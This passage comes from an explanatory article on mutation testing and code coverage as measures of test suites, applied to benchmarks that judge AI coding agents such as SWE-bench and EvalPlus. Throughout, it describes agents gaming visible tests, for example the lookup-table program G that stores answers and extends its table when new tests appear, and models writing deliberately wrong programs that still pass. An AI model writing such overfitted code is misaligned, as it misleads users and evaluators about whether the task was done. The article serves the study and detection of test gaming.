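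| Source of mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model that does not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Each successful mutant is code deliberately overfitted to the tests. Generating such mutants is an efficient way for testers to find gaps in a suite, but it also shows how easily a model that can read a small suite can write a wrong program that passes it. The instructions ruled out complete rewrites and arbitrary constants, so the mutants should look more like program S than program G.

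### The running cost

In principle, a tester has to run the whole test suite again for every mutant. With a five-minute suite and 1,000 mutants, that takes 83 hours. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, by the software security auditor Trail of Bits, gives this example and describes several ways to shorten the job. A tool can try drastic changes first, such as removing a whole line. If the tests don't detect the removal, the tool can skip subtler changes to that line. It can also run a few fast, relevant tests on every mutant and run the full suite only on the mutants that survive them.

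Google has about two billion lines of code and runs more than 500 million tests a day, so it can't mutate everything. Its mutation testing service works on one proposed change at a time, during code review. The service mutates only added or modified lines that at least one test executes, since mutants on unexecuted lines would survive. It makes at most one mutant per line and runs only the tests that execute that line.

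It also skips code that developers rarely want to test, such as statements that write to a log. Across 5,000 code changes, Petrović and colleagues found a median of 820 mutants per change with the traditional method, 77 with one mutant per line, and 7 when the service also skipped uninteresting code. Existing tests still kill 87.5% of the mutants the service generates, so most of the remaining computation reveals no gap in the tests. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, makes this criticism and describes a tool that learns which mutations are worth making, partly by reversing past bug fixes.

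Google's mutation testing service shows developers a few surviving mutants instead of a mutation score, because Petrović and colleagues found no way to present a score that would help a developer decide what to do next. Developers can mark each mutant as worth fixing or not useful. The share they considered useful rose from 15% to 89% as Google added rules for what to skip, though developers gave feedback on only about 3% of the mutants they saw.

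Many of the rejected mutants were not equivalent. One of them changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could kill this mutant by checking the capacity, but the same test would reject a correct program with a different initial capacity. Anyone who uses mutation testing to build tests for agents' code has to avoid such false rejections, which a higher score can hide.

Meta reduces the work by generating few mutants and aiming them at a particular concern. In the system Foster and colleagues report, an engineer describes a problem, such as a past privacy fault. A language model writes a similar fault into existing code, and the system keeps it only if the current tests miss it. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The researchers applied this to 10,795 classes, which are units of code, and obtained 571 tests. Of these, 277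 executed no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, although they thought only about a third were related to privacy.

Like other tests derived from existing code, these can't reveal a bug that is already there. Trail of Bits warns that an agent asked to kill surviving mutants may turn such bugs into requirements. An agent that did this for program S by recording its output would write a test requiring `[[1,10],[2,3]]` to give `[[1,3]]`. The test would kill a mutant and raise the score, but H would fail it.

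### Two assumptions about programmers and faults

The researchers who developed mutation testing in the 1970s relied on two assumptions to justify using small artificial changes to stand in for real mistakes. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis. Budd and colleagues state it as the assumption that a program is either correct or close to a correct one, and they exclude programs that break this rule as "pathological". The second is the coupling effect. According to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

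Together the assumptions support an argument that a program is correct. Suppose that program P passes its tests, and that the tests kill every program close to P that behaves differently from it. By the competent programmer hypothesis, there is a correct program Q that is either P itself or close to it. Both P and Q give the right answer on every test, so the tests do not kill Q. Q must therefore behave exactly like P, so P is correct. Usually far too many programs are close to P to try them all, so testers try only those with a single small change and rely on the coupling effect for the rest.

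Program S fits these assumptions fairly well. It is H with two of the five mutations applied, since it lacks the sort and the maximum, so two small repairs would make it correct. Tests that kill each mutant separately also catch the combination, as the coupling effect would suggest.

G does not fit the competent programmer hypothesis. It has no loop and never compares two intervals, so no small repair could make it merge anything. Tests could kill every non-equivalent mutant of G and still not show that G is correct, because there is no correct program close to it. The same is true of the lookup-table "compiler" in *SpecBench*. The hypothesis assumes that the programmer both understands the task and is trying to do it. An agent may understand how to merge intervals and still write G.

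Budd and colleagues tested their method against someone trying to defeat it, using 11 programs with 25 known errors between them. An expert who knew all the errors tried to construct test data that killed every mutant yet let the faulty program pass. The expert succeeded with five of the errors. In three of those five, the program was missing something, such as a condition or a calculation. Mutation testing has difficulty detecting omissions because it can only change existing code.

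This was a small experiment with essentially one subject. Its adversary, the expert, chose tests to suit a faulty program, but a coding agent that games its tests writes the program to fit them.

### When the agent can see the new tests

Suppose the developer adds the three new tests to the visible suite and asks the agent to try again. The agent can add three entries to G's table. G now passes all six tests, and the suite's score is still 5/5 because it depends only on the tests and the mutants of H. But G still returns `[[1,3],[2,7]]` unchanged.

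The same trick works against any finite suite that the agent can read, whatever its mutation score. A developer can use mutation testing to choose which tests to hold out, but still has to keep them from the agent. The new tests are more useful as feedback for an agent that wrote S by mistake, because an easy way to pass them is to add the sort and the maximum, which turns S into H.

### Mutating the agent's own program

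A user without a reference solution could mutate the agent's program instead. For G, a tool might change each of the three stored answers, and the original three tests would kill all three mutants. The tool might also change the fallback, so that G returns an empty list or `None` instead of the input itself when the input is not in the table. Both of these mutants would survive, because every visible test uses an input that is in the table.

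The score is 3/5, higher than the 2/5 for H with the same tests. The numbers depend on which mutants the tool makes, but the score can't be used to tell a program with stored answers from a correct one. A longer table may even raise the score, since each stored answer is easy to mutate and the test it came from kills the mutant.

The location of the surviving mutants is more informative. The fallback handles every input not in the table, so the survivors show that G could do anything with those inputs and still pass. A developer who looked at them would probably see what was wrong. But honest programs also have code that no test checks, such as the handling of rare errors, and H itself has three survivors. Somebody would still have to read the code and decide whether the unchecked part is a minor case or the whole task.

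A line coverage report, which shows which lines the tests execute, might be enough in some cases. It would not reveal the problem in G, because G does its lookup and its fallback on the same line. If the agent had put the fallback on a separate line, the report would mark that line as never executed, and there would be no need to run any mutants.

All this is an illustration, and there seems to be no published study of whether surviving mutants distinguish gamed programs from honest ones. Gabor and colleagues use other methods to find gamed code, as does *TestJack*.

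The most closely related work uses mutants of an agent's program to judge the agent's tests. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs and write a test for each fix. During training, their system makes variants of the fix and keeps those that fail the benchmark's own tests. Part of the model's reward depends on the share of these faulty variants that its test detects. On a fixed collection of fixes, the trained model's tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect ones, up from 73.0% before this stage of training, and accepted more of the correct ones. About a third of the improvement appeared even when the researchers rewarded only correct fixes. A test can detect every faulty variant even when the original fix is wrong, so Mohsin and colleagues do not treat a perfect score as proof that the fix works.

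Meta has used mutants to look for bugs in newly submitted code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs overnight on changes that another tool has flagged as risky. A language model infers what the change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. The system creates mutants by adding these faults to the previous version of the code. It writes tests that pass on the unmodified previous version and fail on the mutants, then runs them on the new version. A failure may mean that the change contains a bug, or only that it alters the program's behaviour on purpose.

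Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 such failures, some from a simpler version of the system that treats the change itself as the mutant. The engineers confirmed eight bugs, four of them serious, and said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. The study did not look for test gaming. Its method needs an earlier version of the program that behaves correctly, which does not exist for a function that an agent writes from scratch, like `merge`.

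## Whether mutation scores and coverage predict the detection of real faults

A mutation score measures how many planted faults a test suite detects. Users care about the real faults that programmers and agents make, but nobody can count how many of those a suite misses, because the total is unknown. Developers and researchers therefore rely on measures they can calculate, mainly mutation scores and code coverage, but they have long disagreed about how well either predicts whether a suite will detect real faults.

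### Line and branch coverage

Coverage is much cheaper than mutation testing because it takes only one run of the suite. The two most common forms are:

line coverage = lines the tests execute / all executable lines

branch coverage = branches the tests execute / all branches

A branch is one of the directions a program can take at a decision, such as the "true" or "false" side of an `if`. Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage because, when an `if` has no `else`, a single test in which the condition is true can execute every line of a function and never take the "false" branch. Some studies count statements instead of lines, which makes little difference.

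Line and branch coverage do not depend on what the tests check. The visible test `[[1,3],[2,6]]` alone executes every line and branch of program H, so it reaches 100% on both measures, but its mutation score is only 2/5.

Coverage also can't distinguish between test suites when nearly all of them score close to 100%. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), ten configurations of recent language models wrote tests for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. Coverage was close to 100% for every combination of model and prompt, but the mutation scores of the ten configurations ranged from about 90% to 96%.

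### Do tests that catch real faults also kill mutants?

Early studies could not agree even about the same program. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, describe two that used a C program of about 6,000 lines with 38 known faults. One found that suites killed mutants and detected real faults at similar rates. The other used a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation. (A correlation coefficient, *r*, is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.)

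Just and colleagues assembled a much larger sample of 357 bugs from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they isolated a faulty version and a fixed version that differ only in the repair. This collection, Defects4J, became a standard resource, and later studies in the dispute use it.

They first compared developers' test suites with and without one test that a developer had added and that exposes a real bug, which gave 480 pairs of suites. The extra test raised the mutation score in 75% of the pairs and statement coverage in 46%. It also raised the mutation score in 59% of the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same.

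For 73% of the bugs, the test that exposed the bug also killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. About another 10% would need better mutation operators. For the remaining 17%, or 63 bugs, Just and colleagues couldn't think of a suitable operator. In 37 of these, the program used a wrong algorithm, which the developers had to modify or rewrite.

Program G, which looks up stored answers instead of merging intervals, resembles this last group. G fails on `[[1,3],[2,7]]`, but adding that test to the three visible ones kills no more mutants of H, so the mutation score stays at 2/5. A developer who kept only the tests that raised the score would discard the test that G fails.

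Just and colleagues then had three tools generate 35,141 test suites, some of which detected the bug they were tested on. They describe the correlation between mutation score and detection as usually strong or moderate, and it was significantly higher than the correlation for statement coverage in four of the five programs. To control for coverage, they compared pairs of suites on only the mutants that both executed. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that detected the bug had significantly higher mutation scores. Depending on the program, a suite that detected the bug had an average chance of between 66% and 81% of outscoring one that did not, where 50% would mean no relationship.

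### How suite size can mislead

These comparisons did not hold the number of tests fixed. A larger suite kills more mutants and detects more real faults simply because it contains more tests. Suppose that a researcher runs 200 suites on a program with one known fault. Half of the suites are small and half are large, and the researcher sorts them by mutation score:

| | High score: suites that detect the fault | Low score: suites that detect the fault |
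|---|---|---|
| 100 small suites | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| 100 large suites | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All 200 suites | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Among the small suites, a high mutation score makes no difference to the chance of detecting the fault, and the same is true among the large ones. Over all 200 suites, a high score seems to double that chance because size is a confounder: it raises both the mutation score and the detection rate, which creates a correlation between them.

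In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested how well coverage predicts a test suite's effectiveness. They drew 31,000 random suites, 1,000 at each of several sizes, from the developers' tests for five large Java systems. They measured a suite's effectiveness by the mutants it killed, so their results show how well coverage predicts the mutation score but don't directly measure how well it predicts the detection of real faults.

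Inozemtseva and Holmes used Kendall's τ, which compares how two measures rank the same test suites. It is 1 if the measures agree on the order of every pair of suites and 0 if they disagree as often as they agree. Across suites of all sizes, τ between coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of the same size, the results varied by project. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. They concluded that low coverage can help identify code that needs more tests, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is good. They suggested that the mutation score might be a better measure.

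In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) applied the same check to mutation scores, using 231 real faults from Defects4J and 68 from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 test suites of random sizes, then 10,000 more at each of 20 fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, and between about 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed. They concluded that much of the apparent relationship came from suite size.

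Their study also contains evidence in favour of mutation testing. Compared with all suites of the same size, the top-scoring tenth were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the Java faults (by 11% on average) and 59 of the C faults (by 46% on average). A higher score may therefore make little difference to fault detection over most of the range and much more near the top. Papadakis and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real fault, so nearly all of the score reflects mutants that have little to do with that fault.

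### Whether researchers should hold size fixed

The two 2014 studies and the 2018 one seem to contradict each other. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. The group, which includes René Just and Reid Holmes, who had worked on the 2014 studies, argues that test set size is not a confounder and that holding it fixed produces misleading results.

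They also argue that developers add tests to try a new feature or expose a bug, not to reach a certain number, so the suite's size is a by-product. More tests may detect more faults partly because they kill more mutants, and in that case a researcher who holds size fixed removes some of the effect under study. Correlations alone cannot distinguish this situation from true confounding. Drawing tests at random from a large pool is also a poor model of how people or test-generation tools build a suite.

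The tests for `merge` illustrate the difficulty. The three tests that raise the mutation score from 2/5 to 5/5 also double the size of the suite, so it makes little sense to ask whether size or score exposed program S. Adding three tests with intervals in order and none inside another would also have doubled the suite, but would not have exposed S. Comparing suites of the same size can therefore be useful, though a correlation coefficient may be a poor way to do it.

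Chen and colleagues explain why with some statistics. A mutation score can take many values, but a suite either detects a given fault or does not. No straight line can fit such data perfectly, so the correlation cannot reach 1 even if every suite above a certain score detects the fault and every suite below it does not. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share *p* of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

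r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. This maximum is about 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault. When 10% or 90% of them do, it is 0.58.

In a JavaScript compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool exposed one Defects4J fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, and the highest possible correlation is 0.56. With a fifth of the pool, the chance rises above 99% and the formula gives a maximum of about 0.22. A correlation of 0.2 would then look weak despite being close to the maximum. At 11 of the 20 suite sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most faults had a detection rate below 10% or above 90%.

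This is a serious objection to the very low correlations at fixed sizes, though it does not prove that the true relationship is strong. It does not affect the comparison between top-scoring suites and others of the same size, because that comparison uses detection rates directly. The comparison favours mutation testing and is probably the 2018 study's most useful result for a developer.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* compares different ways of deciding whether an output is right while keeping the tests and mutants the same, so suite size cannot explain a difference in scores. It also compares a suite of 4 tests with one of 81, where size could explain a difference, so it reports the number of mutants killed per test as well.

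### Tests written by language models

Most of the test suites in these studies came from developers or from tools that predate language models. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analyses with tests written by 11 language models. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 settings.

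The study used 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J, each with a faulty and a fixed version. In each setting, the model wrote tests for the two versions separately, seeing only the code of the version being tested and some of the surrounding code. This produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

The main analysis uses the suites that the models wrote from the fixed code. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one. This setup corresponds to regression testing, where tests written for correct code should catch mistakes introduced later.

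Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeatedly drew batches of 100 methods with their suites. For each batch they calculated the average coverage, the average mutation score and the share of bugs detected. They then correlated these figures in three ways: over batches from all the models together, over batches from one model at a time, and across models, with one overall average for each of the 13 settings. They call a correlation weak if it is below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7 and strong from 0.7 to 0.9. These are the correlations with real-bug detection:

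| | All models pooled | Within one model | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | weak | 0.863 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.511 | weak | 0.493 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | weak | 0.861 |
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | weak | 0.617 |

The raw score is the share of all the method's mutants that the suite kills. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite executes, so a suite can score highly by testing a small part of the method thoroughly. Across models, the correlation for the normalised score was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that this score does not measure how much of the code the suite executes, and a test cannot detect a bug in code it never executes.

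Suite size explained little of the correlation between mutation score and fault detection. Across models, the correlation for the raw mutation score was still 0.70 with 3 or 5 tests per suite and 0.83 with 10. The number of tests in a suite was also only weakly related to its mutation score. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen suggest that a model writes about as many tests as a method seems to need, so a longer suite often means only that the method is more complicated. In the earlier studies, by contrast, researchers drew a set number of tests from a pool for the whole project, and a larger draw was bound to reach more of the program.

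### What each comparison can support

The correlation across models is useful for choosing a model to write tests. If one model's suites have a higher average mutation score than another's on the same collection of correct programs, they will probably catch more real bugs too. Kendall's τ was 0.76, which means that ranking two settings by mutation score gave the same order as ranking them by bug detection in roughly seven out of eight pairs. Branch coverage predicted bug detection just as well with much less computation, so a developer who only wants to rank models may not need mutation testing.

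With only 13 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.863 runs from about 0.60 to 0.96. The 13 settings are also not fully independent, since two of the models appear twice. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the bugs come from Java projects. Branch coverage may also be less useful where models already reach nearly 100%, as they did on the Python classes.

Suppose a developer has tests from only one agent, and they kill 95% of the mutants in one function and 60% in another. The weak correlations within each model suggest that this difference is a poor predictor of which function's tests would catch a real bug. Some functions have mutants that are easy to kill but bugs that are hard to find. Such differences between functions mostly cancel out when researchers compare models by averaging over hundreds of methods, because every model writes tests for the same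 methods.

The study does not test choosing among several suites for the same function. Each model wrote only one suite for each version of a method, so two batches from the same model differed mainly in which methods they contained. If an agent wrote ten suites for `merge`, a developer could keep the one with the highest mutation score. The results for top-scoring suites in Papadakis and colleagues are closer to this case and suggest that choosing this way would help, at least with tests from developers and older tools.

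The pooled correlations are hard to apply to any decision because they mix differences between models with differences between methods. Similar confusion arose in earlier work. Chen and colleagues point out that a 2014 study of 250 Java projects found a strong correlation between coverage and mutation score across projects, while Inozemtseva and Holmes found a much weaker one within each project. Both results can be right, because a measure can identify which projects have good tests overall and still rank different suites for the same project poorly.

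### When the code is already wrong

All the correlations in the table come from tests that the models wrote from correct code. A user who asks an agent for a new program does not know whether the code is correct and wants to use the tests to find out.

Mutation testing cannot measure how well a test suite detects bugs already in the program, because it needs a suite that passes on the original code. A test that exposes such a bug fails before the tool has changed anything, so the developer has to remove that test, and with it the evidence of the bug, to run the tool. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen therefore calculated no mutation scores for the suites that the models wrote from faulty code. They could still measure coverage, but it correlated only weakly with bug detection in all three comparisons, including the one across models.

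One of their examples is a fault in `StringUtils.equals`, a method in a widely used Java library. The method should report whether two pieces of text contain the same characters, even when they are stored in different types of object, such as a `String` and a `StringBuilder`. The faulty version uses the `String` type's own comparison, which returns "false" for anything that is not a `String`, so it reports that "abc" in a `String` differs from "abc" in a `StringBuilder`.

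The researchers gave a model the fixed version, and it wrote a test requiring the two to be equal. When they gave the same model the faulty version with the same prompt template, it treated the bug as the intended behaviour and wrote a test requiring the two to be unequal.

The second test passes on the faulty code and executes the faulty line. It would also kill a mutant that returned "true" at that point, so it could raise both coverage and the mutation score. But it fails on the developers' fix, so anyone who relied on the suite to judge repairs would falsely reject the correct one.

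Models given faulty code do not always copy the fault into their tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which such models still wrote some tests that exposed the bug, though far fewer than when they were given the fixed code. They also cite evidence that documentation helps a model work out what the code should do. The expected answers in a test need to come from some description of the task, and a model given only the code has to guess at that description.

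### When one agent writes both the program and the tests

Tests that an agent derives from its own program can also lead another agent to undo a later repair. If a test recorded from program S requires `[[4,5],[1,2]]` to give `[[4,2]]`, it fails once a developer adds the missing sort. The next agent may then conclude that the sort was a mistake and remove it.

The agent can get a misleading score without writing a wrong test. Suppose it keeps the three visible tests and adds only `[[1,2],[2,3]]`, with the correct answer `[[1,3]]`. All four tests agree with the task description, and S passes them all. They also cover 100% of its lines and branches. Of the five mutations of H in the earlier example, only three are possible in S, because S has no sort or maximum to remove. The four tests kill all three mutants, so the mutation score is 3/3.

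The same four tests kill three of the five mutants of H, and the two that survive show exactly what S lacks. But the user who asked the agent for `merge` has only S, so they can't mutate H.

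## Using mutants to strengthen the tests that judge agents

A user who has only program S can't mutate H, but benchmark maintainers usually can, because each task comes with a reference solution. The surviving mutants are more useful to them than the mutation score, because each non-equivalent survivor is a wrong program that the benchmark would accept. A test that rejects it may also reject agents' programs with the same fault.

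A tester can then use mutation testing to write new tests. The tester writes a wrong program that passes the current suite, looks for an input on which its output differs from the reference solution's, and adds that input to the suite with the reference solution's answer. For `merge`, the suite of six tests missed a mutant of H that compares each interval with the first merged interval instead of the most recent one. Given `[[1,2],[4,6],[5,8]]`, the mutant returns the list unchanged, while H returns `[[1,2],[4,8]]`. After adding this test, the tester can look for another wrong program that passes all seven.

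### Larger suites and comparisons with the developers' fix

Early work on strengthening benchmarks for language models relied mainly on adding many tests. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which extends HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. HumanEval had an average of 7.7 tests per problem and MBPP had three. According to Kiele and colleagues, EvalPlus has about 80 times as many for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. It creates many of its new tests by altering inputs, for example by adding an element to a list, whereas mutation testing alters the program.

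Even suites of this size have gaps. When Kiele and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for subtly wrong programs, 65 of the results passed both the original tests and the EvalPlus ones. One of the researchers read all 65 and judged that 49 had a bug, nine were equivalent to the correct solution, and seven differed from it only where the problem statement was unclear. For example, one problem asks how often one string occurs inside another, but no test searches for an empty string.

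Later work turned to SWE-bench, where each task involves a whole project. Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that 93 developers screened for OpenAI. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to write more tests from the project and the bug report. The tool found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, despite the screening. The researchers also corrected the program that reads the benchmark's test logs and records which tests passed. Together, the new tests and this correction exposed 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as successes.

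Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches by three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Running all of each project's tests showed that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches had broken something else.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool that compares each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix. It gives a language model both patches, along with code that calls the changed functions, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. On 133 patches where the researchers could also try two existing test generators, PatchDiff found differences for 56 and the generators found none. The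 generators often failed to produce any tests for these projects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well their tests work when they run.

One of the differences came from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers repaired the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which allowed ordinary points but also points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tries to create such a point and passes only if sympy raises an error.

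A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 such patches. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the bug reports lacked enough detail. A version of H that sorts the caller's list in place could be similarly hard to judge. It would return the right answer but leave the list reordered. The task description doesn't rule this out, though some programmers calling H would consider it a bug.

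From the sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the three agents' scores by about six percentage points. This estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong.

### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

PatchDiff starts from patches that agents have already written. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write wrong patches, so that the tests can be ready before an agent makes the same mistake. The process has two stages, and GPT-5 carries out most of it.

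The first stage aims at coverage. The model reads the bug report and the developers' fix and tests, then writes more tests. It reviews its own tests and loosens any that depend on details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a tool traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model then writes tests for any of these lines that the tests don't yet run.

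In the second stage, the model writes up to two mutants per task, each meant to be a plausible but wrong fix that still passes the developers' tests. One task was to make a file reader in the astronomy library astropy accept the marker "NO" in any mixture of upper and lower case. The developers' fix converts the text to upper case before comparing it. The model's mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No", and it passed because the existing tests used only the first two.

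Not every mutant turns out as intended, so SWE-ABS takes a majority vote of three model judgements on each. The judgements cover whether the mutant concerns the reported issue and whether it is equivalent to the developers' fix. On a sample of 100 mutants, the judgements on equivalence agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

SWE-ABS then runs the first-stage tests on the mutants and compares the results with the judges' vote. If a mutant passes but the judges consider it wrong, the model writes a test that the mutant fails and the developers' fix passes. If a mutant fails but the judges consider it equivalent, the test is probably too strict, and the model relaxes it until both the mutant and the fix pass.

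An equivalent mutant, as usually defined, passes every test that the original passes. The mutants that lead SWE-ABS to relax a test must therefore behave differently from the developers' fix in some way that the judges consider unimportant. They are in effect alternative correct solutions, and they help detect tests that would wrongly reject an agent's patch.

The value of equivalent mutants depends on how much they vary. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model only deleted a comment, though it described the edit as a change to how the plotting library matplotlib handles grid lines. The judges correctly called this mutant equivalent, but it could never reveal an overly strict test because it passes every test that the developers' fix passes.

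### What the new tests rejected

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, written by the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches.

On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark can evidently be hard for agents and still have weak tests.

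SWE-bench does not show agents the tests that judge them, so these results are not evidence that the agents gamed visible tests. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled only the main case. In one task, a button in Django's administration pages should have appeared for anyone with permission to add records. The agent's patch showed it only to people who could both add and change records, and no existing test covered a user who could add records but not change them. Yu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests encourages shallow solutions like this, but their study does not test that explanation.

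They also measured how much each stage contributes. They call a task strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass it now fails:

| Tests in use | Strengthened tasks (of 500) | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With coverage-guided tests added | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests based on mutants added | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from asking a capable model for more tests while it could see the developers' fix. Coverage added little, and mutants added another 53 tasks. There was no control in which a model spent the same extra effort on ordinary tests, so some of the gain from mutants may be due to having more tests. Still, the astropy example shows that a mutant can help where a coverage report would not, because the tests had already executed the faulty comparison.

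Running the model for SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 per task, or $4.98 per strengthened task. UTBoost cost $80 per strengthened task, mainly because it strengthened only ten tasks in this comparison. These figures exclude people's time, which was considerable for SWE-ABS because the researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand.

### Tests tied to one solution

The inspection found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the developers' fix that the task did not require. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating their main results. In one case, the testing tool pytest crashed while displaying binary data. The developers' fix displays the data safely and shortens it to 42 characters. The bug report doesn't specify that length, but a new test required it and would have rejected a fix that used pytest's default limit of 240.

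The same thing can happen with `merge`. The input `[[3,1]]` is invalid because the interval starts after it ends, but H returns it unchanged. Another correct program might raise an error, since the task description covers only valid intervals. A test based on H's output would wrongly reject that program, and the test would look like any other in the suite.

Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of all 500 tasks, not of correct patches, and in many of those tasks the new tests rejected no agent's patch. Among the other 447 tasks, the tests rejected at least one patch in 206. That makes 259 tasks where the new tests rejected something, and in about one in five of these the tests were tied to the developers' fix. SWE-ABS had tried to prevent this twice, first with the model's review of its own tests and then with the alternative correct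 solutions.

Without the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total. This figure is more cautious than 19.78% because it doesn't depend on the corrections.

Even so, it is hard to be sure that all the remaining rejections are right. Yu and colleagues call every rejected patch incorrect, and their classification of 100 examples has no category for correct patches that a test rejected. Wang, Pradel and Liu worked with the same 500 tasks and could not decide whether two thirds of the patches they inspected were correct. Some of this contrast is expected, because SWE-ABS aims its tests at the reported issue while PatchDiff looks for any difference in behaviour, but both had to work from the same bug reports.

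One of Yu and colleagues' examples is debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that omit this step fail a new test in which the password is a number. The omission would cause trouble for anyone who had entered their password as a number. But Yu and colleagues don't mention numbers in their summary of the request, so a reviewer could call the conversion either a requirement or an optional precaution.

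Together, the two studies suggest that at least a tenth, and perhaps as many as a fifth, of the passing patches were wrong. The share depends partly on how much one thinks a short bug report implies. Anyone who adds generated tests to a benchmark needs to decide what such reports require, preferably before seeing which agents the decision affects.

### Where SWE-bench stands now

In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI argues that the benchmark is no longer suitable for measuring progress among the strongest models. One of its reasons is the audit described earlier, which found that about 82 often-failed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, have tests that reject correct solutions.

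Scores have continued to rise anyway. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) ran 18 recent models with GitHub's Copilot agent. The models scored from 64.0% to 89.4%, and the highest score corresponds to 447 solved tasks. If about 82 tasks have faulty tests, only 418 do not, so the best model must have passed at least 29 tasks whose tests reject some correct solutions. It may have guessed the details those tests require or followed the project's conventions closely. The developers' fix may also have been in its training data, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge this possible contamination.

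SWE-bench Verified's tests therefore accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, and adding tests can fix only the first problem. Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had already passed, so scores could fall but not rise. Accepting the correct patches would require repairing or removing the original tests that reject them. The patches Yu and colleagues retested also predate most of the models that Goel and colleagues ran, so their study does not show how far the newest scores would fall.

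### What a model can do when it sees the tests

A model that can write wrong patches to help a tester could also write them to satisfy a benchmark. In the experiment by Kiele and colleagues described earlier, each model had a single attempt. The researchers also let Gemini 3.1 Pro try up to three times, with information about what had gone wrong after each failure. These are the shares of problems for which it wrote a program that passed the original tests and failed the EvalPlus suite:

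| | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, up to three | MBPP, one attempt | MBPP, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 87.7% | 98.2% | 79.1% | 96.8% |
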